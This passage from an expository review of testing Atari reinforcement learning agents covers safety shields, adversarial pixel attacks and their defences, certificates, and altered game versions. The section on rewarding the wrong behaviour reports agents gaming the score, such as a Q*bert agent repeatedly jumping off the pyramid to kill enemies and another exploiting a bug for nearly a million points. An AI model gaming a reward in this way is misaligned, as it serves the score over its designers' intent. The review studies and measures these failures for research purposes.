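4. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield gives up and lets the agent do what it originally wanted.

The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule, that all of an action's continuations must be safe. The formal definition requires only one safe continuation, which is enough in a deterministic game because the shield can steer the agent along it. With sticky actions, the emulator might not carry out the planned sequence. An experimenter who adds them also needs to exclude the random number generator from the saved state, or the shield's lookahead will reveal which actions the emulator will repeat.

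A shield that looked three steps ahead was enough to repair every shallow property that the agents had violated. If each step lasts the usual four frames, three steps cover 12 frames, just over the ten-frame limit in the definition of a shallow property. In the main experiments, the shield looked five steps ahead with DQN and IQN, and both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties without further training. It also repaired some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most games.

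The shield made no difference to many of the other properties. Even with the five-step shield, DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every game, and IQN violated 21. A short look-ahead cannot prevent a miss in Bowling, because by the time the shield can detect it, the ball is already rolling and no action can change the result. Looking further ahead soon takes too much computation, since even five steps can involve nearly 1.9 million sequences in a game with all 18 actions. The shield usually needs little computation because it searches only when the agent's own plan turns out to be unsafe.

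### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

This kind of look-ahead shield needs a perfect simulator that it can rewind, which few real systems have. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in the game. Their *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the theory and tested the method on more games, with sticky actions.

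At each step, the shield uses the world model to simulate 512 continuations of the agent's proposed action, each 15 steps long. A separate network estimates the risk beyond that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. The agent may take the action if at least 99% of the continuations look safe. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over. Training penalises this policy for violations but doesn't reward it for points.

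The aim is to keep the probability of a violation in the next 30 steps below 10%. The 2023 theorem supports this only if the world model is very accurate. Let ε be the allowed error in the estimated probability, n the number of steps and δ the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. In every state, the model's predicted probabilities for what happens next may differ from the true ones by at most ε/n, and the number of imagined continuations m must satisfy

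$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With the published settings, ε = 0.09 and n = 30, so the model's error must never exceed 0.003. Nobody has shown that a world model for Atari is that accurate. Even if it were, 512 continuations would give a confidence of only about 75% in each estimate. The 10% limit is also loose, because a policy that only just met it in every two-second window would have almost no chance of finishing a five-minute game without a violation.

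The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. The table compares DreamerV3, the learning method that supplies the world model, with and without the shield. The violations are totals over ten million training steps.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Change | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
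| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in all five games but were still common. In Assault, the shielded agent broke a rule about once every 53 seconds of play on average. In Enduro, a racing game, Rainbow crashed less often without a shield than the shielded agent did.

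Each entry comes from a single training run, and the best scores are particularly unreliable. The shield appears to multiply the best Seaquest score by 30, but in the earlier paper, with an older world model and a stricter rule, it lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040. Training totals include violations from when the world model was still poor, so they don't show how often a finished agent breaks the rules.

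### Shields in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 shield blocks an action if the agent would probably end up in an unsafe situation by continuing as usual. *RECREG* instead checks whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. This should lead to fewer unnecessary interventions, because an agent can safely approach danger as long as the backup policy can still steer it away.

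Goodall and Belardinelli tested *RECREG* on Seaquest with five training runs per method. The surfacing rule in the table requires the agent to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The other rule is the 30-step limit described earlier. The table gives average returns, and violations per 10,000 steps, assuming the published rates are per step.

| Method | Return, surfacing rule | Violations, surfacing rule | Return, 30-step rule | Violations, 30-step rule |
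|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| 2023 shield | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| *RECREG* | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

Both shields greatly reduced violations of the 30-step rule, which ordinary play often breaks. For the surfacing rule, the difference between *RECREG* and no shield could be due to chance, and is probably small because good players follow that rule anyway. *RECREG* had higher returns than the 2023 shield, but with only five runs, that could also be due to chance.

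*RECREG* gives each step a small risk allowance and proves that the total probability of a violation stays below the sum of the allowances. This guarantee is empty for the Seaquest experiments, which allowed a risk of 0.01 per step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps. The allowances can add up to 270, and a probability can't exceed 1. Limiting the total risk to 5% would mean an allowance of about 0.000002 per step, which is too small to check with 512 imagined continuations.

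*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that guarantee safety with high confidence even though the method must learn the transition probabilities from samples. Such a guarantee would be hard to apply to Atari, because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow 2^1024 states and an agent visits almost none of them.

A shield can also fail because its designer was wrong about the game. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues built shields for PPO agents in Seaquest from a logical description of how oxygen runs out. PPO kept enough oxygen in 19% of training episodes without a shield and in all of them with a fixed shield. The researchers then made oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level, and the agent with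 the fixed shield failed every time.

The adaptive shield detects when the game contradicts the shield's description of it, corrects the description and recomputes which actions are safe. It kept the success rate at 100% after the change, although the agent's average score fell from 225 in training to 59. To stay safe, the shield dropped some of its other goals, such as reaching every depth at which a diver appears. Constrained Policy Optimization also never ran out of oxygen in this experiment, but it scored only 20 points because it learned to do very little.

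Some comparisons of shields don't measure safety. *Guardian* (2025) tested several safety guards on five Atari games and used the final average score as its main measure. Its own method scored highest in all five games. In Seaquest, for example, it scored 3,062, compared with 1,894 with no guard. These scores show that the guard didn't hurt performance, but a tester would need violation counts to judge whether it made the agent safer.

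### When points reward the wrong behaviour

The best-known examples of Atari agents that earn points in ways the designers never intended come from *Back to Basics* (2018), which trained agents with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a policy's weights and keeps those that score well. In Q*bert, one agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the pyramid so that the enemy would follow and die. This earned points, and the agent did it over and over.

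*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, reports that the game doesn't count this jump as a lost life, so the agent could continue until the time limit. If so, a labelling function that monitors the life counter would label the whole performance safe, while one that tracks the player's position would flag the first jump as unsafe.

Another Q*bert agent found a bug that nobody had reported before. After the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game didn't move on to the next one. Instead, the platforms blinked, and the agent collected close to a million points while hopping around with no obvious purpose. By return alone, this was an outstanding episode, and a policy that found the bug in every game would also have an excellent CVaR.

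Bugs can also make good play look terrible. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in some games, including Video Pinball and Defender, the score counter returns to zero at one million and the emulator reports a reward of minus one million. A weaker agent that never reaches one million can then score higher. In a worst-case test, the best episode might appear to be the worst, and a method that penalises variance would learn to avoid it. A tester should look for single rewards of about minus one million before calculating any measure of risk.

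### Who decides what counts as unsafe?

The researchers chose the rules for these tests themselves, and some, such as the demand for a strike in Bowling, are hard to defend as safety requirements. Removing those rules could change the headline figure of 24 considerably, so the figure is not a general measure of how unsafe Atari agents are.

Losing a life is a harder case because it can be good play. In *First return, then explore* (2020), an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. This saved time, but the agent then often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the ALE prevents a player on the last life from reaching the next level. The researchers therefore ended this agent's episodes at the first death.

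The objection is much weaker for a rule like the one about overheating. An agent that breaks this rule loses a life, and it can always avoid doing so by holding fire for a moment. If violations were generally part of good play, preventing them should lower scores, but Giacobbe and Kroening found that their shielded agents scored slightly higher on average across many games. This doesn't rule out a useful violation in one of those games, but it suggests that most of the violations the shield prevented gained the agents nothing.

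Results for individual rules are more useful than a total, because a reader who disagrees with some of the other 42 rules can still use a result such as "this agent overheats the gun from 12 of 30 starts". A tester should write the rules before seeing the agent play and give a reason for each. The report should list rules that any competent player would follow in a separate table from those that demand expert play. It should also include a recording wherever an agent scores more by breaking a rule.

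## Testing against deliberately altered observations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an agent's observation, chosen to make the agent act badly. In the usual Atari test, an attacker may change every pixel of each screen by at most a small amount, ε, before the agent sees it. The game continues from its true state. Common values of ε are 1/255 and 3/255, or one and three of the 255 steps from black to white, which a person would hardly notice. With ε = 1/255, attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reduced a DQN agent's average score in Freeway from 34 to 0.

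The attacker represents faulty sensors or tampering in a real system. Sticky actions and extra episodes don't change the images the agent receives, so an agent can do well in every test described so far and still fail when its observations are altered.

### A decision process with an attacker

Zhang and colleagues call their formal model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, plus a set B(s) of observations the attacker may show when the true state is s. In Atari, B(s) contains every picture whose pixels all lie within ε of the real ones. The agent chooses its action from the altered picture, but the game moves on from the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this model with robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition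 probabilities change.

For a fixed policy π, the expected return under the worst possible attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where p is the probability of moving to state s' and R is the reward for doing so. The attacker picks the picture ŝ that leads to the lowest return, taking into account everything it can do later.

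An attacker can make a good policy perform worse than a random one. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attack has a discounted return of 100. If the attacker can disguise any state as any other, that policy's return falls to 0, while a policy that chooses each action by coin toss gets 50 with or without the attack. The best defence may therefore have to be random. In some problems, no policy is best from every starting state.

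The model also gives a limit on the damage. Let D be the most that an allowed alteration can shift the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any group of actions). The expected discounted return then falls by at most

$$2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) r_{max}\, D$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most one point, the factor in front of D is 19,802. Like TRPO's bound, this one is therefore far too loose to guarantee anything at practical settings, but it motivates a training method.

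### The worst step and the worst episode

Suppose an agent is about to walk straight on, and an attacker could trick it into turning left or right instead. The left turn leads to an empty room and the right turn to a narrow ledge.

| Action | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 10 | 9 |
| Left | 6 | 6 |
| Right | 8 | 0 |

An attacker that judges each decision separately sends the agent left, because 6 is the lowest number in the first column. An attacker that plans ahead sends the agent right and then tricks it into stepping off the ledge. Testing with only the first attacker would give a worst case of 6, when the true worst case is 0.

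In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues argue that a robust policy should avoid places where one mistake is disastrous, as well as reacting less to altered pixels. They give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Training the network to react less to altered pixels helps on both routes, but even a small deviation on the dangerous one can be fatal.

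Finding the worst attack on a whole episode is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. Learning to choose thousands of pixel values directly is very hard, so an attack called PA-AD learns which direction to push the agent's policy and uses a gradient calculation to find the pixel changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits this approach with making learned attackers feasible for Atari. A learned attacker may still miss the worst attack.

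### Certifying one action

A tester can also calculate whether any allowed alteration could change the agent's action. Take a tiny network that estimates the value of each Freeway action from two pixels, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- up: 3 + 4x − 6y = 3.8
- wait: 3 + 2x − 2y = 3.6
- down: 1 + x + y = 1.7

If each pixel can change by 0.01, the value of "up" can change by at most 0.01 × (4 + 6) = 0.1. The same calculation for the other actions gives these ranges:

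| Action | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3.70 | 3.90 |
| Wait | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| Down | 1.68 | 1.72 |

The action "up" is certified because its lowest value exceeds the highest value of every other action, so the agent will choose it whatever the attacker does within the limit.

If each pixel can change by 0.02, the lowest value of "up" is 3.60 and the highest value of "wait" is 3.68, so the certificate fails. However, no attack of this size works, because "up" leads "wait" by 2x − 4y = 0.2 and the attacker can reduce that lead by at most 0.12. The ranges overlap only because the calculation uses a darker x for one action and a brighter x for the other. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists. In a deep network, software passes such ranges through one layer after another, which usually makes them looser.

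Certifying actions guarantees a minimum return only if every action in the episode is certified. Zhang and colleagues achieved this in Pong, but they consider a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks. If 98% of decisions are certified, an episode of 1,000 decisions has 20 that an attacker could exploit, and one early mistake can change the rest of the episode. For a PPO agent that samples its actions, the calculation can only bound how much each action's probability changes.

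### Defences from 2020 to 2022

Agents can be attacked during training to make them more robust, but an earlier method that does this on half of the frames failed when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Attacks at ε = 1/255 reduced the agent's score in Road Runner from 22,944 to 14. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effects of alterations build up over an episode, so strong attacks during training can leave the agent nothing to learn from, while it learns little from weak ones.

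Three later defences use the ranges instead. They are history by now, but newer papers still use them as baselines.

SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to DQN's training. For each state in a training batch, it estimates how close any other action's value could come to the preferred action's under the worst alteration of the observation. The penalty applies unless the preferred action stays ahead by a fixed margin.

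*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which adjusts the margin to the decision. For DQN, the gap between two actions' ranges should be at least half the difference between their ordinary values. In the example above, "up" and "wait" differ by 0.2, so the gap should be at least 0.1, but it is only 0.06, a shortfall of 0.04. RADIAL multiplies the shortfall by the difference of 0.2, so the penalty is small when the wrong action is almost as good as the right one.

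WocaR, from Liang and colleagues in 2022, also considers later attacks. It trains a second value network whose target is

$$r + \gamma \min_{a \in A_{adv}(s')} Q(s', a)$$

where A_adv(s') is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state. The agent then favours actions with a high value on this pessimistic estimate as well as the ordinary one. WocaR also penalises sensitivity to altered pixels more heavily where the choice of action matters most, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong.

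Liang and colleagues compared the three defences with ε = 3/255. PGD (projected gradient descent) alters the picture in ten small steps to change the agent's action. MinBest lowers the probability of the agent's best action, and PA-AD is the learned attacker.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
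| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.4 | 19.8 | 12.3 |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
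| Bank Heist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 45,527 | 0 | 2,985 | 203 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |
| Road Runner | WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 |

WocaR's lowest score under attack is higher than those of the other two defences in every game. But it still loses 81% of its score in Road Runner and 61% in Freeway, so it is robust only relative to the other defences.

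The main experiments with SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR all use these four games, out of about 60 in the full suite. Zhang and colleagues call Pong one of the simplest Atari environments, and Liang and colleagues describe Pong and Freeway as simpler. Two of the four standard games are therefore easy. Road Runner is the most informative of the four, and Pong hardly distinguishes between the defences.

Most of these results also come from agents that learn action values, but Oikarinen and colleagues applied RADIAL to the policy optimisation method A3C in three of the games. Under PGD with ε = 5/255, an ordinary A3C agent's score in Road Runner fell from 34,420 to 350, while the RADIAL version's fell only from 34,825 to 31,545. This is encouraging for policy optimisation, but RADIAL-DQN also withstood PGD before PA-AD defeated it.

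All these scores are averages over episodes, so they measure an agent's average performance under the worst attack, not its performance in the worst episode. RADIAL-DQN's average of 1,290 in Road Runner has a standard deviation of 4,015, which suggests many scores near zero and a few high ones.

### Certificates for a whole episode

Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues developed in 2021, gives a guarantee about the return itself. The agent adds random Gaussian noise to every observation, and the tester records its scores over many noisy games. An attacker's small alteration is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can't change the distribution of scores much.

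Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the total size of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes in the episode. If the agent reaches a score C with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, then under attack

$$P(\text{return} \ge C) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a whole-number score that can't be negative, the expected score is the sum of the probabilities of reaching 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bounding each probability therefore bounds the expected score too.

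More noise protects against larger attacks but makes the game harder to see. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games with σ = 1 and only 80% with σ = 2. The formula guarantees these win rates:

| Total attack size τ | Guaranteed with σ = 1 | Guaranteed with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 63% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% |

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMP, a training method that aims to improve this trade-off. CAMP trains a DQN agent on noisy observations, with a training objective that favours a wide gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Adding this objective directly made the agent overestimate its values, so the agent also learns to imitate a second network that is trained in the ordinary way.

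Wang and colleagues tested CAMP on cart-pole, a driving simulation called Highway, and three Atari games: Freeway, Bank Heist and a version of Pong that lasts one round. They played 10,000 noisy games for each certificate. The main result, a doubling of the certified return, comes from cart-pole. In the Atari games, CAMP also beat ordinary training with noise, but Wang and colleagues call those gains more subtle and plot them without listing exact scores. Without noise or attacks, CAMP won 91% of its Pong rounds and averaged 4 points in Freeway. The Freeway games used the hard mode, so that score isn't comparable with the 30 or more in the table of attacks.

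The certified attacks are also much smaller than those in the PGD tests. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 frame by a single grey level gives a total size of √7,056 = 84 grey levels. In Freeway, CAMP's advantage was clearest for total sizes between about 38 and 102. An attacker who changed every pixel by one grey level (ε = 1/255) would exceed 102 before finishing the second frame, and in the usual tests the attacker can alter every frame of the episode.

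These certificates cover the average return and the probability of reaching a given score. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify a measure that penalises risk:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx E[R] + \frac{\beta}{2} \text{Var}[R]$$

When β is negative and close to zero, this is approximately the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is similar to the quantity that APO is designed to increase.

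Li and colleagues found that moderately cautious training usually gave higher certified bounds than neutral training, even when they certified only the average return. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Their example of a machine that wears out suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make it put off a necessary repair, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on repairs.

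This is a reason to test whether APO's variance penalty also protects against altered observations, but not evidence that it does. Li and colleagues used only Lunar Lander, cart-pole and the machine problem. They also assumed that the attacker alters only the first observation, whereas an attacker in an Atari game can wait for a dangerous moment.

### When the attack is too weak

An attack shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it achieved. In the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, an undefended A3C agent scored 1,109 in Bank Heist and 1,103 under PGD with ε = 1/255. It was almost perfectly robust by this test, but its greedy worst-case reward was only 0.5. That measure uses ranges of possible network outputs to find every action an attacker might cause, then takes the worst-looking one at each step. It can be too pessimistic, because loose ranges include actions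 that no attack can produce. The true worst case could therefore lie almost anywhere between 0.5 and 1,103. With larger alterations, at ε = 3/255, PGD halved the score.

Attacks that rely on a PPO agent's value network can make the agent look more robust than it is. The value network estimates how good a state is, so an attacker who uses it finds an altered observation that looks like a bad state, but seeing that observation doesn't necessarily make the agent act badly in the real state. On a simulated hopping robot, such an attack reduced the score of Zhang and colleagues' defended PPO agent only from 3,704 to 3,698. Stronger attacks that don't rely on the value network reduced it to 1,224.

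*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, also warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation protocol, and recommends adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence. Someone testing an Atari agent can make several checks:

- Use several attacks, including one that plans over the whole episode, and report the lowest average score. In the table above, PA-AD did the most damage to most defended agents, but PGD did more damage to the undefended DQN in every game.
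- Give the attacker full knowledge of the network and the defence, and more time to search. Zhang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 steps to 50, and the scores of their best agents fell no further.
- Run the same attack on an undefended agent, and compare it with random noise of the same size. An attack that does no better than noise isn't working.
- Increase ε until the agent fails. At ε = 1 the attacker can show any picture it likes, so an agent that still scores normally either faces a faulty attack or ignores the screen.
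- Compare the attacked score with a certificate where one is available. A wide gap between them means that the worst case is still unknown.

Altering the pixels has no effect on an agent whose actions don't depend on the screen. When Oikarinen and colleagues made RADIAL's margin too strict, the agent scored 4,870 in Road Runner both without an attack and under PGD at every attack size they tried. With the standard setting, the agent scored 44,495 without an attack and 23,820 under PGD at ε = 5/255. A report should therefore always give the score without an attack alongside the score under attack.

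### What a pixel limit leaves out

The largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning changes. If a car of brightness 200 moves one pixel across a road of brightness 100, the pixels at its edges change by 100 grey levels. A test with ε = 1/255, which lets each pixel change by at most one grey level, excludes this tiny movement but allows faint noise over the whole screen.

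Larger limits don't solve the problem, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They attacked DP-DQN, a defence that cleans up each picture before the agent acts on it. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 30.0 points under PGD at ε = 1/255 and 29.0 at ε = 15/255. Rotating the picture by one degree lowered the score more, to 27.2.

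The SHIFT attack generates realistic images that show the agent a different situation. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images, and steers it towards images that make the agent choose a bad action. In a driving simulator, one version removes the pedestrians from a crossing, and another shows the car already past it. The second version reduced DP-DQN's Freeway score to 10.6. In Pong, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN had withstood PGD perfectly but lost almost every point to both versions of SHIFT.

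These results don't contradict a certificate for ε = 1/255, because SHIFT isn't restricted to that limit. It also assumes a strong attacker who knows the true state, the policy and the defence. But a claim that an agent copes with misleading images in general needs to be tested against attacks of this kind as well as pixel noise.

None of these attacks changes the game, so an agent with a certificate for every action could still fail if the cars drove faster or the rules changed. The tests also don't apply directly to agents that read the console's memory, such as those in the APO experiments. Changing a byte by one might move a car slightly or remove a life, so a tester would have to decide separately for each byte what counts as a small change.

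## Testing on changed versions of the games

To find out whether an agent has learned a game or only one version of it, a tester trains it on the standard game, freezes the policy and runs it on versions that differ in colours, objects, how things move or what earns points. The agents in *STORI*, by contrast, trained from scratch on each changed version. Sticky actions, frame skip and all other settings stay the same, so that any large difference in score comes from the change.

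### Measuring the change in score

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measure the effect as a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(S_{new} - R_{new}) - (S_{old} - R_{old})}{|S_{old} - R_{old}|}$$

S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, where "new" refers to the changed game and "old" to the standard game. Zero means the agent's lead over random play stayed the same, and −100% means the lead disappeared.

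For example, their PPO agent scored 18 in standard Pong and −15 in a changed version. Random play scored −20.6 in both. The agent's lead therefore fell from 38.6 points to 5.6:

$$PC = \frac{5.6 - 38.6}{38.6} \approx -85\%$$

Subtracting the random score matters when a change to the game makes points easier to get. In Asterix, replacing the hero with Obelix raised the random score from 219 to 2,063. PPO's score fell 35%, from 8,588 to 5,594, but its performance change, which subtracts the random scores, was −58%.

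The formula is unreliable when an agent barely beats random play in the original game. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 in the original to 80 in a version with only two pins, but the random score rose from 63 to 90, which gives a performance change of about −370%. A report should therefore include all four scores.

The agents' scores in this study are also interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of results. To test a claim about bad episodes, a tester can replace the mean with the 5th percentile or CVaR in the same formula.

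### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can play well by following either the ball or the computer's paddle. Both habits earn similar rewards in the standard game, so training does little to favour following the ball. Researchers call a habit a shortcut if it works only because of such a coincidence.

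Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that PPO agents had learned to rely on the opponent. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents could not catch the ball. The usual way of inspecting a network, a map of the parts of the screen that most affect its decision, had not revealed this reliance, since the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player.

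That result leaves some doubt, because a missing paddle might confuse an agent for other reasons. A variant called "lazy enemy" is a more precise test. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, it overwrites the opponent's vertical position in the console's memory with the previous value. The opponent stays visible but still, and the ball moves as usual. An agent that follows the ball should play as well as before, but one that copies the opponent will wait in the wrong place.

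The calculation above uses this changed version. PPO and DQN both went from winning almost every point to losing most of them, with DQN's score falling from 19 to −15. IMPALA, which like PPO is a policy optimisation method, fell only from 9 to 6, so agents don't always learn this shortcut.

The 2024 paper also repaired the fault, which is strong evidence for the explanation. Its agents, called SCoBots, convert the screen into a list of objects and relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. A person can read this list and delete entries. When the opponent's position was deleted from the distance relation, the agent had to rely on the ball's position, and it played well in the changed versions too.

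### Six agents on 32 variations

"Lazy enemy" is one of more than 224 variations of 33 games in HackAtari, a toolkit that edits the console's memory during play. Delfosse and colleagues used 32 of these variations, covering 17 games, to test six agents that play from pixels: PPO, IMPALA, DQN, C51 and two newer relatives of DQN. The agents had trained on the standard games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and each played 30 episodes of every version.

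The researchers mostly chose changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, because an agent that fails in a harder game may just lack the skill. An agent that fails in an easier game probably never learned what its high score suggested. The table shows average scores before and after the change for people and the two policy optimisation methods.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
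|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the player's fighter is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
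| Breakout: new colour for paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Across all the variations, the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores fell by 0.5 for IMPALA and by between 1.0 and 1.4 for the other five agents. IMPALA stayed above the human reference on average, but its scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Most of these drops are far too large to be explained by chance over 30 episodes.

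The failures have different causes. In Boxing and Breakout only a colour changed, so the agents must have depended on how objects looked. In Kangaroo the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agents had learned to put fighting enemies first, so removing the enemies removed their source of points. They failed at what the designers intended, but they had been maximising the reward they received, so their score of zero is better evidence of a badly chosen reward than of poor perception.

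Some changes did not lower scores. PPO scored 413 in Breakout when every block was red, slightly more than its usual 391, and IMPALA's score in Star Gunner rose from 166,881 to 878,106 when some of the enemies stood still. Small details of a change can also reverse the result. In Freeway, PPO scored 8 with the cars stopped in one arrangement and 39 with them stopped at the edge, so a tester who tries only one variation per game could conclude either that the agent copes with the change or that it doesn't.

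Delfosse and colleagues suggest that IMPALA may have lost less because of its network or its training method. But the paper describes PPO's network both as the standard small one and as one in IMPALA's style, so comparing the two agents can't show which explanation is right.

Agents that receive a description of the objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by new colours, but most of them still failed when the gameplay changed. SCoBots had the smallest average drop in score, about 0.2 on the human-normalised scale. However, they scored only 21 points in standard Breakout, compared with PPO's 391, so their scores had less room to fall.

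If an agent performs worse after a colour change, it might have relied on the recoloured object, or any unfamiliar image might lower its performance. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a control for this in Breakout. One change recolours the bricks, and another recolours the score display and the wall above, which affects a similar number of pixels but nothing the player needs. If both changes lower performance equally, reliance on the bricks does not explain the drop. The experiment also tests ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, so it can show when a weakness develops.

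### How good is the human comparison?

Delfosse and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128, or about eight or nine per game. Each person practised one standard game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a changed version for 15. Average scores rose on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

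Everyone played the changed version last, after nearly half an hour of play, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. A control group that played the standard game again would have shown how much. People had also read a description of the game's objective, scoring and controls before they started, so they knew they were supposed to rescue the baby kangaroo, while the agents had only the points to guide them.

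The study compares changes in performance rather than levels of skill. The human players were beginners, and in the changed version of Boxing they did no better than PPO. In Star Gunner, PPO's score fell from 29,288 to 15,781 when the mountains disappeared, but people averaged only 2,937 in that version. The human scores are good evidence that most of the changes don't make the games harder, which the argument about shortcuts depends on, but they are weaker evidence about how well people transfer a skill.

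### JAXtari: games that are easier to change

HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in its memory. In Kangaroo it can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, because their positions are part of the game's program. *JAXtari* (Delfosse and colleagues) avoids this limit by rewriting 45 games from scratch, so a tester can edit the rules directly.

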